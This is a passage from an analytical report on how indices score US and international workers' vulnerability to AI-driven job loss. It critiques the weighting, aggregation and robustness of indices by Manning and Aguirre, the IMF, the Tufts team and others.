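2. They convert each component to a z-score and reverse the sign for age.
3. They average the four z-scores with equal weights.
4. They convert the average to a percentile rank from 0 to 1, again weighted by employment.

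For example, an invented occupation has z-scores of −0.8 for wealth, −0.2 for transferability and −0.4 for density. Its share of older workers is 0.9 standard deviations above average, which counts as −0.9. The average of the four values is −0.575. If occupations employing 18% of workers have a lower average, this occupation scores 0.18.

A percentile rank only compares workers with each other. If everyone's savings fell by half, almost no score would change, though everyone would be less prepared for a layoff.

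The procedure comes from general guidance on composite indices. Manning and Aguirre cite the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. The Centre also audited the INFORM risk index. The handbook describes ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results, and covers z-scores, extreme values and equal weights in detail. Climate research had no visible part in the index. The paper cites no work on climate or disasters, even though "adaptive capacity" and "vulnerability" are central terms in that research, and it does not discuss the questions that divided climate researchers, such as whether exposure is part of vulnerability.

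Manning and Aguirre chose equal weights for simplicity and transparency, and say they take no position on how much each component matters. According to the OECD handbook, equal weights are still weights and may "disguise the absence of a statistical or an empirical basis". Equal weights also don't give components equal influence when the components are correlated. The correlations in the paper imply that the average of the four components has a correlation of roughly 0.67 with wealth, 0.64 with transferability, 0.63 with density and only 0.25 with age. Workers in occupations with many older people tend to have more savings and more transferable skills and to be in denser locations, which offsets much of the penalty for age.

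The handbook's ninth step is to compare an index with something measurable that it should track. For example, an index of conditions for new businesses should be higher where more firms start up. For adaptive capacity, the obvious comparison would be the earnings of people who have lost their jobs. The paper compares its index with AI exposure, but not with any data on those earnings.

### Who has high exposure and low capacity

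Manning and Aguirre measure AI exposure with the β score of Eloundou and colleagues. They cite an estimate by Bick and colleagues that predicted exposure correlates at about 0.67 with actual AI use by occupation. The exposure ratings date from 2023, while the data on workers run up to 2025, so the results combine recent data on savings and skills with an older assessment of what AI can do.

Exposure and adaptive capacity are positively correlated across occupations (0.502). The 56.9 million managers and professionals have an average exposure of 0.40 and an average capacity of 0.73. The 17.8 million workers in office and administrative support have higher exposure, at 0.53, but lower capacity, at 0.36.

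Wealth is the main reason for the overall correlation. Taken one at a time, the components correlate with exposure at 0.59 for wealth, 0.43 for density, 0.23 for transferability and 0.15 for the share of older workers. Since a high share of older workers lowers the index, its correlation counts negatively:

0.59 + 0.43 + 0.23 − 0.15 = 1.09 (using unrounded figures)

Dividing by 2.19, the standard deviation of the sum of the four z-scores, gives 0.50, almost exactly the published figure. Wealth contributes just over half of the total, density nearly two fifths and transferability a fifth, while age lowers the total. Highly exposed workers look adaptable mainly because they have money and work in big cities, and much less because their skills suit other jobs.

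The quarter of workers most exposed to AI comprises 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million ("around 70%" in the Brookings summary) have above-median adaptive capacity, 4.5 million are in the second-lowest quarter for capacity, and 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the lowest. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, each capacity quarter would contain about 9 million of these highly exposed workers, or 6.25% of the workforce. The lowest quarter therefore contains about a third fewer than expected by chance, though still more than the second-lowest. The most exposed jobs tend to fall into two groups, professional work with high capacity and clerical work with low capacity.

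Manning and colleagues list ten highly exposed occupations whose adaptive capacity falls below their cut-off of 0.25. Together, these occupations employ 6.1 million people, and they estimate from Lightcast data that 86% of these workers are women. Three occupations account for about 5 million of the total: general office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants outside legal, medical and executive offices (1.7 million) and medical secretaries (831,000). The other seven include insurance sales agents, payroll clerks and court clerks.

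With so few occupations, the total depends on the cut-off. The group includes insurance sales agents, who score 0.24, but not the 965,000 receptionists, who score 0.30. Raising the cut-off to just above 0.30 would add about 1.3 million people. In Manning and Aguirre's book-chapter version of the study, which covers 300 occupations, the group has only 3.3 million members.

### A single vulnerability score

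To shade the points on a chart, Manning and Aguirre also combine the two measures into one number:

vulnerability score = √[(1 − adaptive capacity) × AI exposure]

This is a geometric mean, like the one INFORM uses for risk, so an occupation scores zero if it has no AI exposure or the highest possible capacity. Secretaries have an exposure of 0.59 and a capacity of 0.14, so they score √(0.86 × 0.59), or about 0.71. Software testers are slightly more exposed, at 0.60, but have a capacity of 0.97, so they score √(0.03 × 0.60), or about 0.13.

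| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity | Vulnerability score | Among the 6.1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.76 | No |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Legal secretaries | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.69 | No |
| General office clerks | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 | Yes |
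| Software testers | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.13 | No |

The score and the cut-offs give different results for some jobs. Interpreters have a higher vulnerability score than any of the ten occupations in the group of 6.1 million because they are highly exposed to AI. They fall outside the group because their adaptive capacity is just above the cut-off. Office clerks are in the group despite scoring lower than legal secretaries. Manning and Aguirre present the score only as a visual aid. A government that used it to rank occupations for support would put interpreters first, although the cut-offs would exclude them.

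### Where these workers are

Manning and Aguirre also calculated the share of workers with high AI exposure and low adaptive capacity in 927 metropolitan areas and smaller towns. The share averages 3.9% and ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%, with 90% of areas between 3.1% and 5.2%. It is among the highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, because universities and state governments employ many clerks. Some small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma also have among the highest shares. The share is lower in San Jose (2.9%) and Seattle (3.1%).

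The differences between areas are small for anyone deciding where to direct money. An area near the top of the usual range has about 5,200 such workers per 100,000, compared with 3,100 near the bottom. The map also reflects local conditions only through each area's mix of occupations, because each occupation has one national capacity score. An office clerk in Laramie counts as having the same savings, age and local job market as an office clerk in Manhattan. If clerks in small towns have less money and fewer nearby employers than clerks in large cities, the map understates the difference between them.

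### Repeating the calculation with open data

Rerunning the original calculation requires Lightcast's proprietary employment data. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability*, a software release from June 2026, rebuilt the index from public sources. It replaced the Lightcast density measure with government figures on employment and land area and kept the other components. Across 388 occupations, which employ 95.6% of the workforce, the correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity was 0.474, close to the original 0.502.

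The main correlation therefore does not depend on Lightcast's data. But since the replication uses the same four components, it would reproduce any mistake in choosing them. Manning and Aguirre report that the correlation and the concentration of vulnerable workers in clerical jobs also hold when they change how they measure skill and age or how they combine the measures. The Brookings summary says that the scores of individual occupations are more sensitive to such changes.

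### Limits

The index's most important limit is that, like the exposure scores, it does not predict who will lose a job. A secretary's score of 0.14 describes only how she would probably fare if she were laid off. Manning and Aguirre say no strong measure of displacement risk exists yet, which is why they show exposure next to capacity.

A second problem is that an occupation's score hides large differences between its members. Manning and colleagues compare two computer network architects. One is 30, lives in San Francisco and has worked in several industries, while the other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Both get the occupation's high score. Athey and colleagues find in Swedish data that the effects of job loss vary as much among people of similar age and schooling as they do between groups with different ages and schooling. The Brookings summary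 proposes using the scores to target and streamline eligibility for transition assistance, but a rule based on occupation alone would exclude the older architect and include an office clerk with a large inheritance. The summary also suggests using the scores to decide which groups of workers governments should collect better data on. Mistakes about individuals would matter less for that use.

Combining the components into one score also loses information, as it does for neighbourhoods. Two occupations could both score 0.20, but workers in one might need longer unemployment benefits because they have no savings, while workers in the other might need retraining because their skills are hard to use elsewhere.

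Finally, most of the evidence comes from layoffs in otherwise stable economies, such as factory closures, where other employers are still hiring. The Brookings summary concludes that the index may be most informative when displacement is "relatively isolated". If AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of jobs left may matter more than workers' savings or skills. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerks moving into child care, which has low AI exposure. A large influx of clerks could make child care workers more vulnerable too. If AI made whole sets of skills redundant, a high transferability score today would be a poor guide to the jobs open to a worker later.

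## How is vulnerability to AI scored for places, countries and platform workers?

Manning and Aguirre's index covers what workers own and can do, but not what their government would do for them. Two clerks with equal savings and skills would get the same score even if only one lived in a country with generous unemployment benefits and free retraining.

An assessment of a whole society has to include public support for displaced workers, partly because mass layoffs strain it. Other people's taxes can fund benefits for one displaced clerk, but if employers cut several hundred thousand jobs in a year, benefit spending rises while wage tax revenue falls, and training colleges run out of places. The overall result then depends less on each household's savings than on the benefit system, the tax base, retraining capacity and the competence of the government.

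### A framework for societies, so far without job loss

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapted methods for measuring resilience to disasters so that governments and AI developers could assess how well a country would withstand harm from advanced AI. They sort indicators into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poverty or weak public services.
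- Coping capacity covers the means to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as emergency services.
- Adaptive capacity covers public policies and other measures that reduce a risk over the medium to long term.

In the US index, adaptive capacity consists of resources that workers have, while in the framework it consists mostly of things that governments and institutions do. A rich country with no relevant policies would score low on both vulnerability and adaptive capacity.

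The groups also overlap. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing, which would have separated it cleanly from coping, but decided this would be too hard to measure. Some of their vulnerability indicators, such as the number of cyberattacks and the presence of terrorist groups, count as hazards under the IPCC's newer definition. They expect users to assess the rest of the hazard with tests of what AI models can do.

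A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, pointed to some gaps, including in medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the government's own cybersecurity. It produced no overall score. The main difficulty was deciding what level of resilience is good enough. Without a defined target or comparable figures for other countries, the trial couldn't establish whether Australia's results were adequate. Many of the sources were rankings, which show how a country compares with others but not whether it is safe.

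The trial covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues suggest adding other risks, such as over-reliance on AI and failures in financial markets, but not mass job loss. A version for job loss could keep the three groups and replace the indicators. The right-hand column below is only a sketch.

| Group | Indicators proposed for cyberattacks | Possible indicators for job loss |
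|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages; share of workers without unemployment insurance; towns that depend on one employer |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of security professionals; speed of installing software fixes | Share of lost pay that benefits replace; new claims that benefit offices can process in a month; the government's room to borrow |
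| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards | Retraining places, and the share of trainees who find work; wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take worse jobs; statistics that link layoffs to AI |

A target may be easier to set for job loss. If benefit offices can process 50,000 new claims a month and a plausible wave of layoffs would bring 100,000, the shortfall is clear without ranking countries. But that calculation needs an estimate of the layoffs, which the framework doesn't supply.

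### The IMF's preparedness index

Some of the country data for a labour version already exist in the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, which covers 174 economies. IMF staff put each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1 with min-max scaling, then average the indicators within four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The index is the average of the four dimensions. In the 2024 release, Singapore scored 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.63 and India 0.49, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. The article ranks India 72nd, although the IMF advises against using the index for rankings because many of its indicators record people's perceptions.

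The IMF designed the index to show how ready an economy is to adopt AI, so it gives little weight to help for people who lose their jobs. Only two of the 11 indicators in the labour dimension directly concern such help. They are the share of the population with social protection and the quality of policies such as retraining and job matching. Going from the worst country's social protection to the best country's adds 1/4 × 1/11, or about 0.02, to the total score. The same improvement in how well the law adapts to digital businesses adds at least 0.08, because that indicator's dimension has only two or three indicators.

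Countries score higher on two other indicators if individual firms can set wages flexibly and if the market determines pay. The IMF reasons that flexible pay encourages adoption, though it acknowledges in its documentation that centralised bargaining could help to retrain and protect workers. A country with fast internet, flexible wages and limited benefits could therefore score well, adopt AI early and leave its displaced workers badly off. For job loss, the index mixes conditions that could bring the hazard sooner with conditions that help people adapt. It also has no measure of sensitivity, such as how much households depend on the jobs at risk.

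It also does not show how many jobs AI could affect, which the IMF estimates separately. The IMF's head, Georgieva (2026), writes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, and about 60% in advanced economies. According to the IMF's launch text, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024), poorer countries face less immediate disruption because they have fewer high-skilled jobs, but many lack the infrastructure and skills to benefit. In October 2026 Georgieva still saw no apparent effect on the job market overall, although IMF research in Asia and the Pacific found that employer demand had fallen by about 10% in highly exposed occupations.

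The index's scores describe 2023, and the latest documented revision, in December 2024, only withdrew the overall scores of nine economies with too little data. IMF economists have since published narrower measures. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, compare the demand for new skills with the supply in each country. They recommend education and reskilling where demand is stronger, and helping firms use the skills, through innovation and access to credit, where supply is stronger. F&D (2026), the IMF's magazine, lists Sweden and the Netherlands among the countries short of trained workers. Whether demand or supply is stronger matters for adaptive capacity, because retraining displaced clerks does little good where no employer wants the new skills.

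Another IMF measure comes closer to measuring the hazard because it uses records of AI use. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026) uses data on Anthropic's Claude models from January 2025 to February 2026 to calculate how concentrated the value of AI use is across occupations. The concentration index is close to 1 in developing economies, where a small professional group accounts for most of the value, and averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income ones. If layoffs follow use, they would start in a narrow set of jobs in poorer countries, but the measure doesn't cover how the workers laid off would fare afterwards.

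### Mapping technical potential and job losses in the United States

Two US projects have produced figures for smaller areas. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) models 151 million workers in 923 occupations and about 3,000 counties. It compares the skills used in each occupation with more than 13,000 AI tools. The index is the share of an occupation's wage value that lies in skills language models can perform using existing tools.

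By this measure, AI can technically perform work worth 11.7% of US wages, about $1.2 trillion. Computing and technology jobs, where adoption is already visible, account for 2.2%, or $211 billion. The larger figure also includes administrative, financial and professional work in every state. It is an upper limit because it counts a skill once AI has been shown to perform it in at least one context. It excludes physical work by robots.

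Chopra and colleagues compare the Iceberg Index to a map of earthquake zones, which marks places at risk without predicting when an earthquake will happen. The comparison is generous because seismic maps commonly give the chance of strong shaking within a set number of years, while the index includes no probabilities. It measures one part of the hazard, the technical potential, and leaves out adoption, sensitivity and adaptive capacity.

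In a test of part of the model, pairs of occupations that it treats as very similar matched, with 85% recall, the moves that workers actually make between jobs. This supports using such data to find new jobs for displaced workers, but it doesn't show that places with high scores will lose more jobs. GDP, income and unemployment explain less than 5% of the variation in the index. This means that the index measures something different from those statistics, but it doesn't show that the index predicts job losses either.

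Chakravorti (2026), in *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, goes on to estimate job losses. The American AI Jobs Risk Index comes from a team at Tufts University. It puts 9.3 million jobs at risk over the next two to five years, about 6% of the 151 million it covers. With slower or faster adoption the figure ranges from 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The accompanying methodology, Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, sets out the calculation:

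1. The team estimate how often people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to automate each kind of work, relative to how common that work is in the economy.
2. They assume that the most automated tasks are already 25% automated, and scale the other tasks to match.
3. They move every task the same distance along an S-shaped growth curve.
4. They work out how much work remains in each occupation and how much expertise it requires. An equation that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson fitted to past decades of employment data turns these changes into job losses.
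5. They reduce the predicted losses in physical jobs.

In the third step, if p is the share of a task that AI automates now and q is the future share, the baseline is

ln[q ÷ (1 − q)] = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + 5

A task that is 10% automated today becomes 94% automated, one at 1% becomes 60%, and one at 0.1% becomes only 13%. Small differences in today's usage data therefore lead to large differences in predicted losses, and those small differences are hard to measure for rarely automated tasks.

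Digital Planet states that distance along the curve, here 5, has no set conversion to calendar years, so the "two to five years" in the headline does not come from the formula. The 25% in the second step is also an assumption. The published range reflects different speeds of adoption and does not include any error from applying an equation from past decades to AI.

The adjustment for physical work appears to contain an error. The team rate how physical each job is from 1 to 5, then subtract 1 and divide by 5 to get a scale from 0 to 1. This gives a maximum of 0.8, whereas dividing by 4 would have given the intended scale. If the calculation follows the written method, only jobs rated above 4.75 are fully protected from predicted losses, instead of all jobs rated above 4.

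The team left out new jobs that AI may create because they found the evidence too weak, so the estimate isn't a forecast of total employment. Chakravorti describes the findings as "scenario-based rather than deterministic", and the 9.3 million figure is less certain than its precision suggests.

The index defines "vulnerability" as the likelihood that AI exposure leads to job loss. In climate terms, this is mostly a forecast of the hazard, with some allowance for how sensitive employment in each occupation is to automation. It leaves out what happens to people after they lose their jobs. The Tufts team classes 38% of US workers as "AI-proof", and these workers are also the lowest-paid. Many of them would be highly vulnerable in the contextual sense, because they could hardly afford a layoff from any cause.

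Using different definitions of vulnerability can reverse a ranking. San Jose has the highest predicted displacement of any major metropolitan area in the Tufts index, but its share of workers with high exposure and low capacity is below average in Manning and Aguirre's data. Both could be right, because its software developers may be more likely to lose their jobs and also better placed to recover. A government that funded the places with the highest "vulnerability" would fund San Jose under the Tufts index but not under Manning and Aguirre's. University towns rank high on both, but for different reasons. Tufts lists Ann Arbor and Boulder because they have many knowledge workers, while Laramie and Stillwater rank high in Manning and Aguirre's index because of their clerks.

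### Freelancers in Kenya

Neither US map fits people who find work through online platforms such as Upwork. They have no single employer, usually lack employee protections, and spend much of their time on unpaid tasks such as writing proposals. In *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) built separate scores for four kinds of freelance work and compared the scores with a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviews with 20 of them.

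The language model GPT-4 rated each task from 1 to 10 on five characteristics, including how easily it splits into separate pieces and how much it depends on context. Latif then checked and adjusted the ratings. From them he calculated how far AI could substitute for the worker, automate the task completely or enhance the worker's output. The disruption score combines the three:

disruption = 1 − (1 − substitution) × (1 − automation) × (1 − enhancement)

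All four kinds of work score at least 0.89. The formula makes high scores almost inevitable, since three middling inputs of 0.5 produce a score of 0.875. It also counts help to the worker as disruption, on the reasoning that people have to adjust to welcome changes too.

For paid tasks, the vulnerability score adds substitution to automation and gives automation a weight of 1.5. For unpaid tasks, it subtracts enhancement, because AI that drafts a proposal saves the freelancer time. Overall scores run from −1 to +1. In the survey, freelancers rated their worry about losing work to AI from 0 to 4.

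| Work | Score, paid tasks | Score, unpaid tasks | Unpaid share of work | Overall vulnerability | Workers' average worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.32 | −0.45 | 35% | 0.05 | 2.44 |
| Virtual assistance | 0.42 | −0.66 | 20% | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| Transcription | 0.53 | −0.41 | 32% | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Web and software development | 0.66 | −0.46 | 26% | 0.37 | 2.00 |

Writers have the lowest score and worry the most. The credit for unpaid work explains only part of their low score, because they also score lowest on paid tasks alone. Market evidence supports their worry more than their score. Latif cites a study by Hui and colleagues, who found that freelancers offering writing services on Upwork got 4.7% fewer jobs and earned 5.1% less a month after ChatGPT's release. The model rates drafting as a task in which AI mostly helps the writer, and it doesn't account for clients who decide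 they no longer need a writer.

The comparison is weak evidence either way. Only 41 people answered the question about worry, and Latif recruited some participants through others. He also used interviews with workers to adjust the model's inputs, so the model and the survey are not fully independent. The survey ran from January to July 2024, before AI agents could do much of a freelancer's work unaided.

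The model covers the hazard, measured as AI's potential effect on each task, and one part of sensitivity, the extent to which a task earns money. It leaves out adaptive capacity, which is the main theme of the workers' accounts. Jasper, who had built up a firm and a client base, said his team used to finish three websites a month and could now finish three a week, and that he wasn't really worried. Iris, a virtual assistant who had left a marketing job to care for a sick newborn, feared that automation would end her online work. In a regression on the survey data, freelancers with more control over their workload and greater satisfaction with their finances were more confident of finding work over the next six months. Age, education and years of experience made no significant difference. About 79% thought they could probably or definitely move to other work if AI replaced part of what they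 did.

Confident workers do not always succeed, however. Theo, a developer, told Latif in March 2024 that AI was making everything easier, but by the end of September he was struggling to find similar software work and was considering a move into video editing and marketing.

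## How much do the rankings depend on the builder's choices?

Latif's score ranks four kinds of freelance work in the same order whether or not it gives credit for unpaid tasks, with writing lowest and software development highest. The ranking therefore passes one small robustness test, though it conflicts with the freelancers' own worries. Many other indices are less stable because their rankings change when the builder changes an indicator, a formula or the group being compared.

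A thorough robustness test covers every stage of building the index. The tester lists the reasonable options at each stage, such as two sets of indicators and three ways of scaling them, and builds an index from every combination or from a large random sample of combinations. Each place then gets a range of ranks. A county that ranks between 3rd and 9th out of 100 in every version is a safe candidate for help, while one that ranks anywhere from 3rd to 60th is not. Changing one choice at a time can miss the biggest shifts because choices interact. Six choices with two options each give 64 possible indices, but changing them one at a time from a single starting index covers only seven.

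For the CDC's SVI and the University of South Carolina's SoVI, the choice of indicators causes most of the variation in ranks. The size of the areas and the boundaries of the study region also affect the ranks, but less consistently. SoVI, which relies on principal component analysis, is less stable than designs that sort indicators into themes. Bekaert and colleagues recommend that governments require tests of weights, indicators and aggregation before using any climate index to set priorities.

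### Agreement among country indices

Garschagen and colleagues compared several country indices in 2021 and, according to Bekaert and colleagues, found major inconsistencies in how the indices rank countries on risk and exposure. The indices agreed more on socio-economic vulnerability and on the capacity to cope and adapt.

Much of the disagreement between rankings arises because indices with similar names measure different things. Germanwatch's Global Climate Risk Index uses past losses from extreme weather. The Physical Vulnerability to Climate Change Index uses only geophysical and climatic factors and deliberately leaves out social conditions. A low-lying island that no cyclone has hit for a decade could look safe on the first index and highly vulnerable on the second. Neither ranking would be wrong, but a donor would be mistaken to treat the two as interchangeable.

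National vulnerability indices can agree simply because they separate rich countries from poor ones, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. Neighbourhoods in New York and New Jersey differ less than countries do, and the three scores for them had correlations of only 0.35 to 0.75. Comparing groups of US office workers is more like comparing those neighbourhoods than comparing countries.

### Ranks that depend on who else is in the data

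Most scaling methods measure a place against the others in the data set, so adding or removing places can change how the others rank. The invented counties Alder, Birch and Cedar scored 0.58, 0.40 and 0.33 for vulnerability. Suppose the planner adds a retirement county, Dunmore, where income per head is $40,000, 40% of residents are over 65 and 8% of households have no car. The range for over-65s widens from 12–20% to 12–40%, which cuts Birch's score on that indicator from 1.00 to 0.29.

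| County | Score without Dunmore | Score with Dunmore |
|---|---|---|
| Dunmore | – | 0.53 |
| Alder | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Birch | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Cedar | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Cedar now ranks as more vulnerable than Birch, although nothing has changed in either county. If there were money for two counties, Birch would have received some before Dunmore joined the list, but now it would rank last and receive none.

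SoVI has a more serious version of the same problem. The same census data can give very different results for a county depending on whether the builder analyses the whole United States, a group of states or one state. Z-scores, like min-max scores, depend on the comparison group, and so do the components that PCA finds. If income and age were correlated across the country but not within Florida, the Florida version of the index would have different components with different meanings. Weighting the components by how much variation they explain, instead of equally, does not seem to fix this.

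Some of the instability may reflect real differences in what an indicator means from place to place. Lacking a car makes it harder for a household to escape a flood in rural Louisiana, but it is ordinary in Manhattan. But a builder who lets PCA choose the components can't tell these regional differences from chance patterns in the data.

PCA can also give an indicator the wrong sign. Unemployment should raise vulnerability, but a rise in unemployment often lowers a county's SoVI score. This can happen because each variable contributes to several components. Suppose unemployment has a weight of +0.3 on a component that mostly reflects poverty and −0.5 on one that mostly reflects the population's age, and the builder counts both components as raising vulnerability. The net weight is −0.2, so more unemployment makes the county look safer, and a reader couldn't tell this from the final map alone.

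### When a strength hides a weakness

How the components are averaged can also reverse a ranking, even when the data and the comparison group stay fixed. Suppose occupations P and Q have scores from 0 to 1 on four components of adaptive capacity, where higher is better. P scores 0.9 for savings, 0.9 for local jobs, 0.1 for transferable skills and 0.5 for age. Q scores 0.55 on all four.

| Rule for combining the scores | P | Q | Lower capacity |
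|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.55 | Q |
| Arithmetic mean, 40% weight on skills | 0.50 | 0.55 | P |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.55 | P |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.55 | P |

With a simple average, Q's workers would be first in line for help. With the geometric mean, P's very low score for skills pulls down the whole result:

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5)^(1/4) = 0.45

P would now rank first. A modest change in the weights has the same effect. The order reverses once skills count for about a third of the average instead of a quarter.

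The right rule depends on whether one resource can replace another. Savings can cover rent during a job search but may do little for later wages. P's savings therefore make up for its workers' narrow skills if the harm of interest is a missed rent payment, but probably not if it is a permanent fall in pay, in which case an average overstates P's capacity.

The geometric mean also has a weakness, because its results depend on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every score in the example leaves the gaps between the occupations unchanged but puts P back in front, by 1.56 to 1.55. This matters for Manning and Aguirre's US index, which averages z-scores. An occupation with below-average savings has a negative z-score, and a geometric mean needs positive numbers, so the builder would first have to choose how far to shift the scale upwards.

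### Weights and overlapping components

If two of an index's four indicators measure nearly the same thing, that thing gets half the weight. In the US index, such overlap adds the most weight to wealth, because wealth has a correlation of 0.36 with both skill transferability and job density.

Researchers often choose equal weights because they lack an alternative. *Multi-Criteria Model Validity*, a student's critique of SoVI, quotes the index's builders as choosing them "in the absence of a defensible method for assigning weights". Papanikolaou pointed out that PCA does not provide such a method either, in comments on a draft of the US index that used both simple averages and PCA. Ideally, he wrote, the weights would reflect how much each component protects displaced workers.

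The correlations in Manning and Aguirre's paper allow an estimate of how much the weights matter. The table below compares the equal-weight average of the four components with averages that use other weights, before any conversion to percentiles.

| Version | Correlation with AI exposure | Correlation with the equal-weight version |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Wealth counts double | 0.57 | 0.97 |
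| Age counts double | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Without wealth | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Without transferability | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Without density | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Without age | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| First principal component | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The correlation with AI exposure is positive in every row, so the paper's main finding holds. But the size of the correlation varies almost twofold, and it depends on including either wealth or density in the index. With only transferability and age, the correlation would be 0.06.

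The rankings of individual occupations change more than the overall pattern does. If scores followed a bell curve and two versions had a correlation of 0.9, about three quarters of the workers in the lowest quarter of one version would also be in the lowest quarter of the other. At a correlation of 0.72, only about 60% would be. Manning and colleagues accept that results for single occupations are sensitive to the method, and the table suggests how sensitive they could be.

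The first principal component, used in the last row of the table, gives the same sign to wealth, transferability, density and the share of workers aged 55 or over, because all the correlations among them are positive. A large share of older workers would then raise an occupation's adaptive capacity, the opposite of what the research on displaced workers suggests. A builder would have to notice this fault, which SoVI's treatment of unemployment shares, and correct it by hand.

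Whether having older workers should raise or lower an occupation's vulnerability score is debatable. Older workers find it harder to get new jobs, but Papanikolaou points out that future earnings make up a much larger share of a young worker's total wealth. A lasting 10% pay cut lowers a 25-year-old's income for about four decades, but a 60-year-old's for only a few years. An index of the chance of re-employment should rate occupations with many older workers as more vulnerable, while an index of lifetime losses might do the same for occupations with many young workers.

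Weights based on evidence would also depend on which harm is being measured. Wealth would get a large weight for spending in the months after a layoff. It might get almost none for wages in the next job, and the correlation between capacity and exposure would then drop towards the 0.30 in the table. Manning and Aguirre mention expert panels and causal forests as possible sources of weights. A causal forest is a machine-learning method that can estimate how the effect of a layoff varies with people's characteristics. It needs records of many displaced workers, and these would come from past layoffs, which may not resemble those that AI causes.

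### What the online appendix varied

Manning and Aguirre ran robustness checks of their own, which they describe in the paper's online appendix. They changed:

- the measure of transferability, using the diversity of an occupation's skills or other parts of the O\*NET database
- the measure of age, including the share of workers under 25
- the method of putting the components on a common scale
- whether the index includes job density
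- whether it includes how routine the work is
- the method of combining the components, including PCA

They call the findings "largely robust". The checks touch most stages of construction, so they are good evidence for the broad pattern that exposed professionals have high capacity and clerks have low capacity. The open-data version also supports this pattern.

But none of these versions includes family circumstances, such as a partner's income. A secretary whose spouse earns a good salary can probably manage a job transition better than a single parent with the same savings. If such factors matter more than density or age, every version would be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

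### A quarter is always a quarter

Capacity scores are percentile ranks, so about a quarter of US workers fall below the cut-off of 0.25 whether the economy is in a boom or a depression. A government that recalculated the index every year to evaluate its retraining programme would find the same share each time. If clerks rose out of the lowest quarter, workers in other occupations would take their place.

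The same applies to AI exposure. If better models raised every occupation's exposure score by 0.2, the ranking would not change. The most exposed quarter would contain the same 37.1 million people, and 6.1 million of them would still have low capacity to adapt. The 6.1 million figure measures the overlap between two groups of fixed size, so it can't show whether workers as a whole are becoming more exposed or less able to adapt.

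Fixed thresholds would avoid this. For example, an index could count the workers whose savings cover less than three months of spending, and that number would fall if households saved more. Similarly, Smits and Huisman's fixed formula makes their country index comparable over time. A fixed threshold is still a choice, and the builder has to justify three months instead of two or six. Relative ranks remain useful for the narrower purpose of deciding whom to help first with a given budget.

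### Three totals for vulnerable US workers

Published descriptions of Manning and Aguirre's study give three different numbers of workers with high exposure and low capacity. The January 2026 working paper gives 6.1 million. The abstract on the book chapter's web page gives 3.3 million. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, the opening chapter of the same book, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give 7.2 million.

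| | Working paper | Book chapter's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 356 | 300 |
| Share of the US workforce covered | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Workers in the most exposed quarter | 37.1 million | 34.7 million |
| Of these, above-median capacity | 26.5 million (71%) | 23.9 million (69%) |
| High exposure and low capacity | 6.1 million (4.2% of workers) | 3.3 million (2.5% of workers) |

The 3.3 million could come from an older draft or a later revision, because the dates don't show which version is later. The working paper is dated 9 January 2026, while the chapter's web page gives only the book's year, 2026. In the EconPapers catalogue, one record dates Manning and Aguirre's chapter to 2025, but the working paper's record lists it as forthcoming in 2026.

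The January paper had at least one earlier draft, and a large occupation can apparently move in or out of the vulnerable group between versions. NBER (2025), the US economics research organisation that issued the working paper, lists the study among the papers for a Stanford workshop on 18–19 September 2025. In comments dated 27 September, Papanikolaou refers to it by a different title and describes the vulnerable workers as concentrated in customer service, administrative support and clerical jobs. Customer service representatives are not among the ten vulnerable occupations in the January paper.

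The extra occupations in the larger version do not obviously explain the gap between 6.1 million and 3.3 million. They cover four percentage points of the workforce, or about 6 million people. If 4.2% of those people were vulnerable, as in the whole sample, they would account for about 250,000 of the 2.8 million difference. Leaving them out would also shift everyone else's percentile, but only slightly. General office clerks would rise from 0.22 to 0.23 at most, still below the 0.25 cut-off. So either the smaller version left out some of the largest vulnerable occupations, or the versions also differ in their data or definitions. Neither abstract gives a reason.

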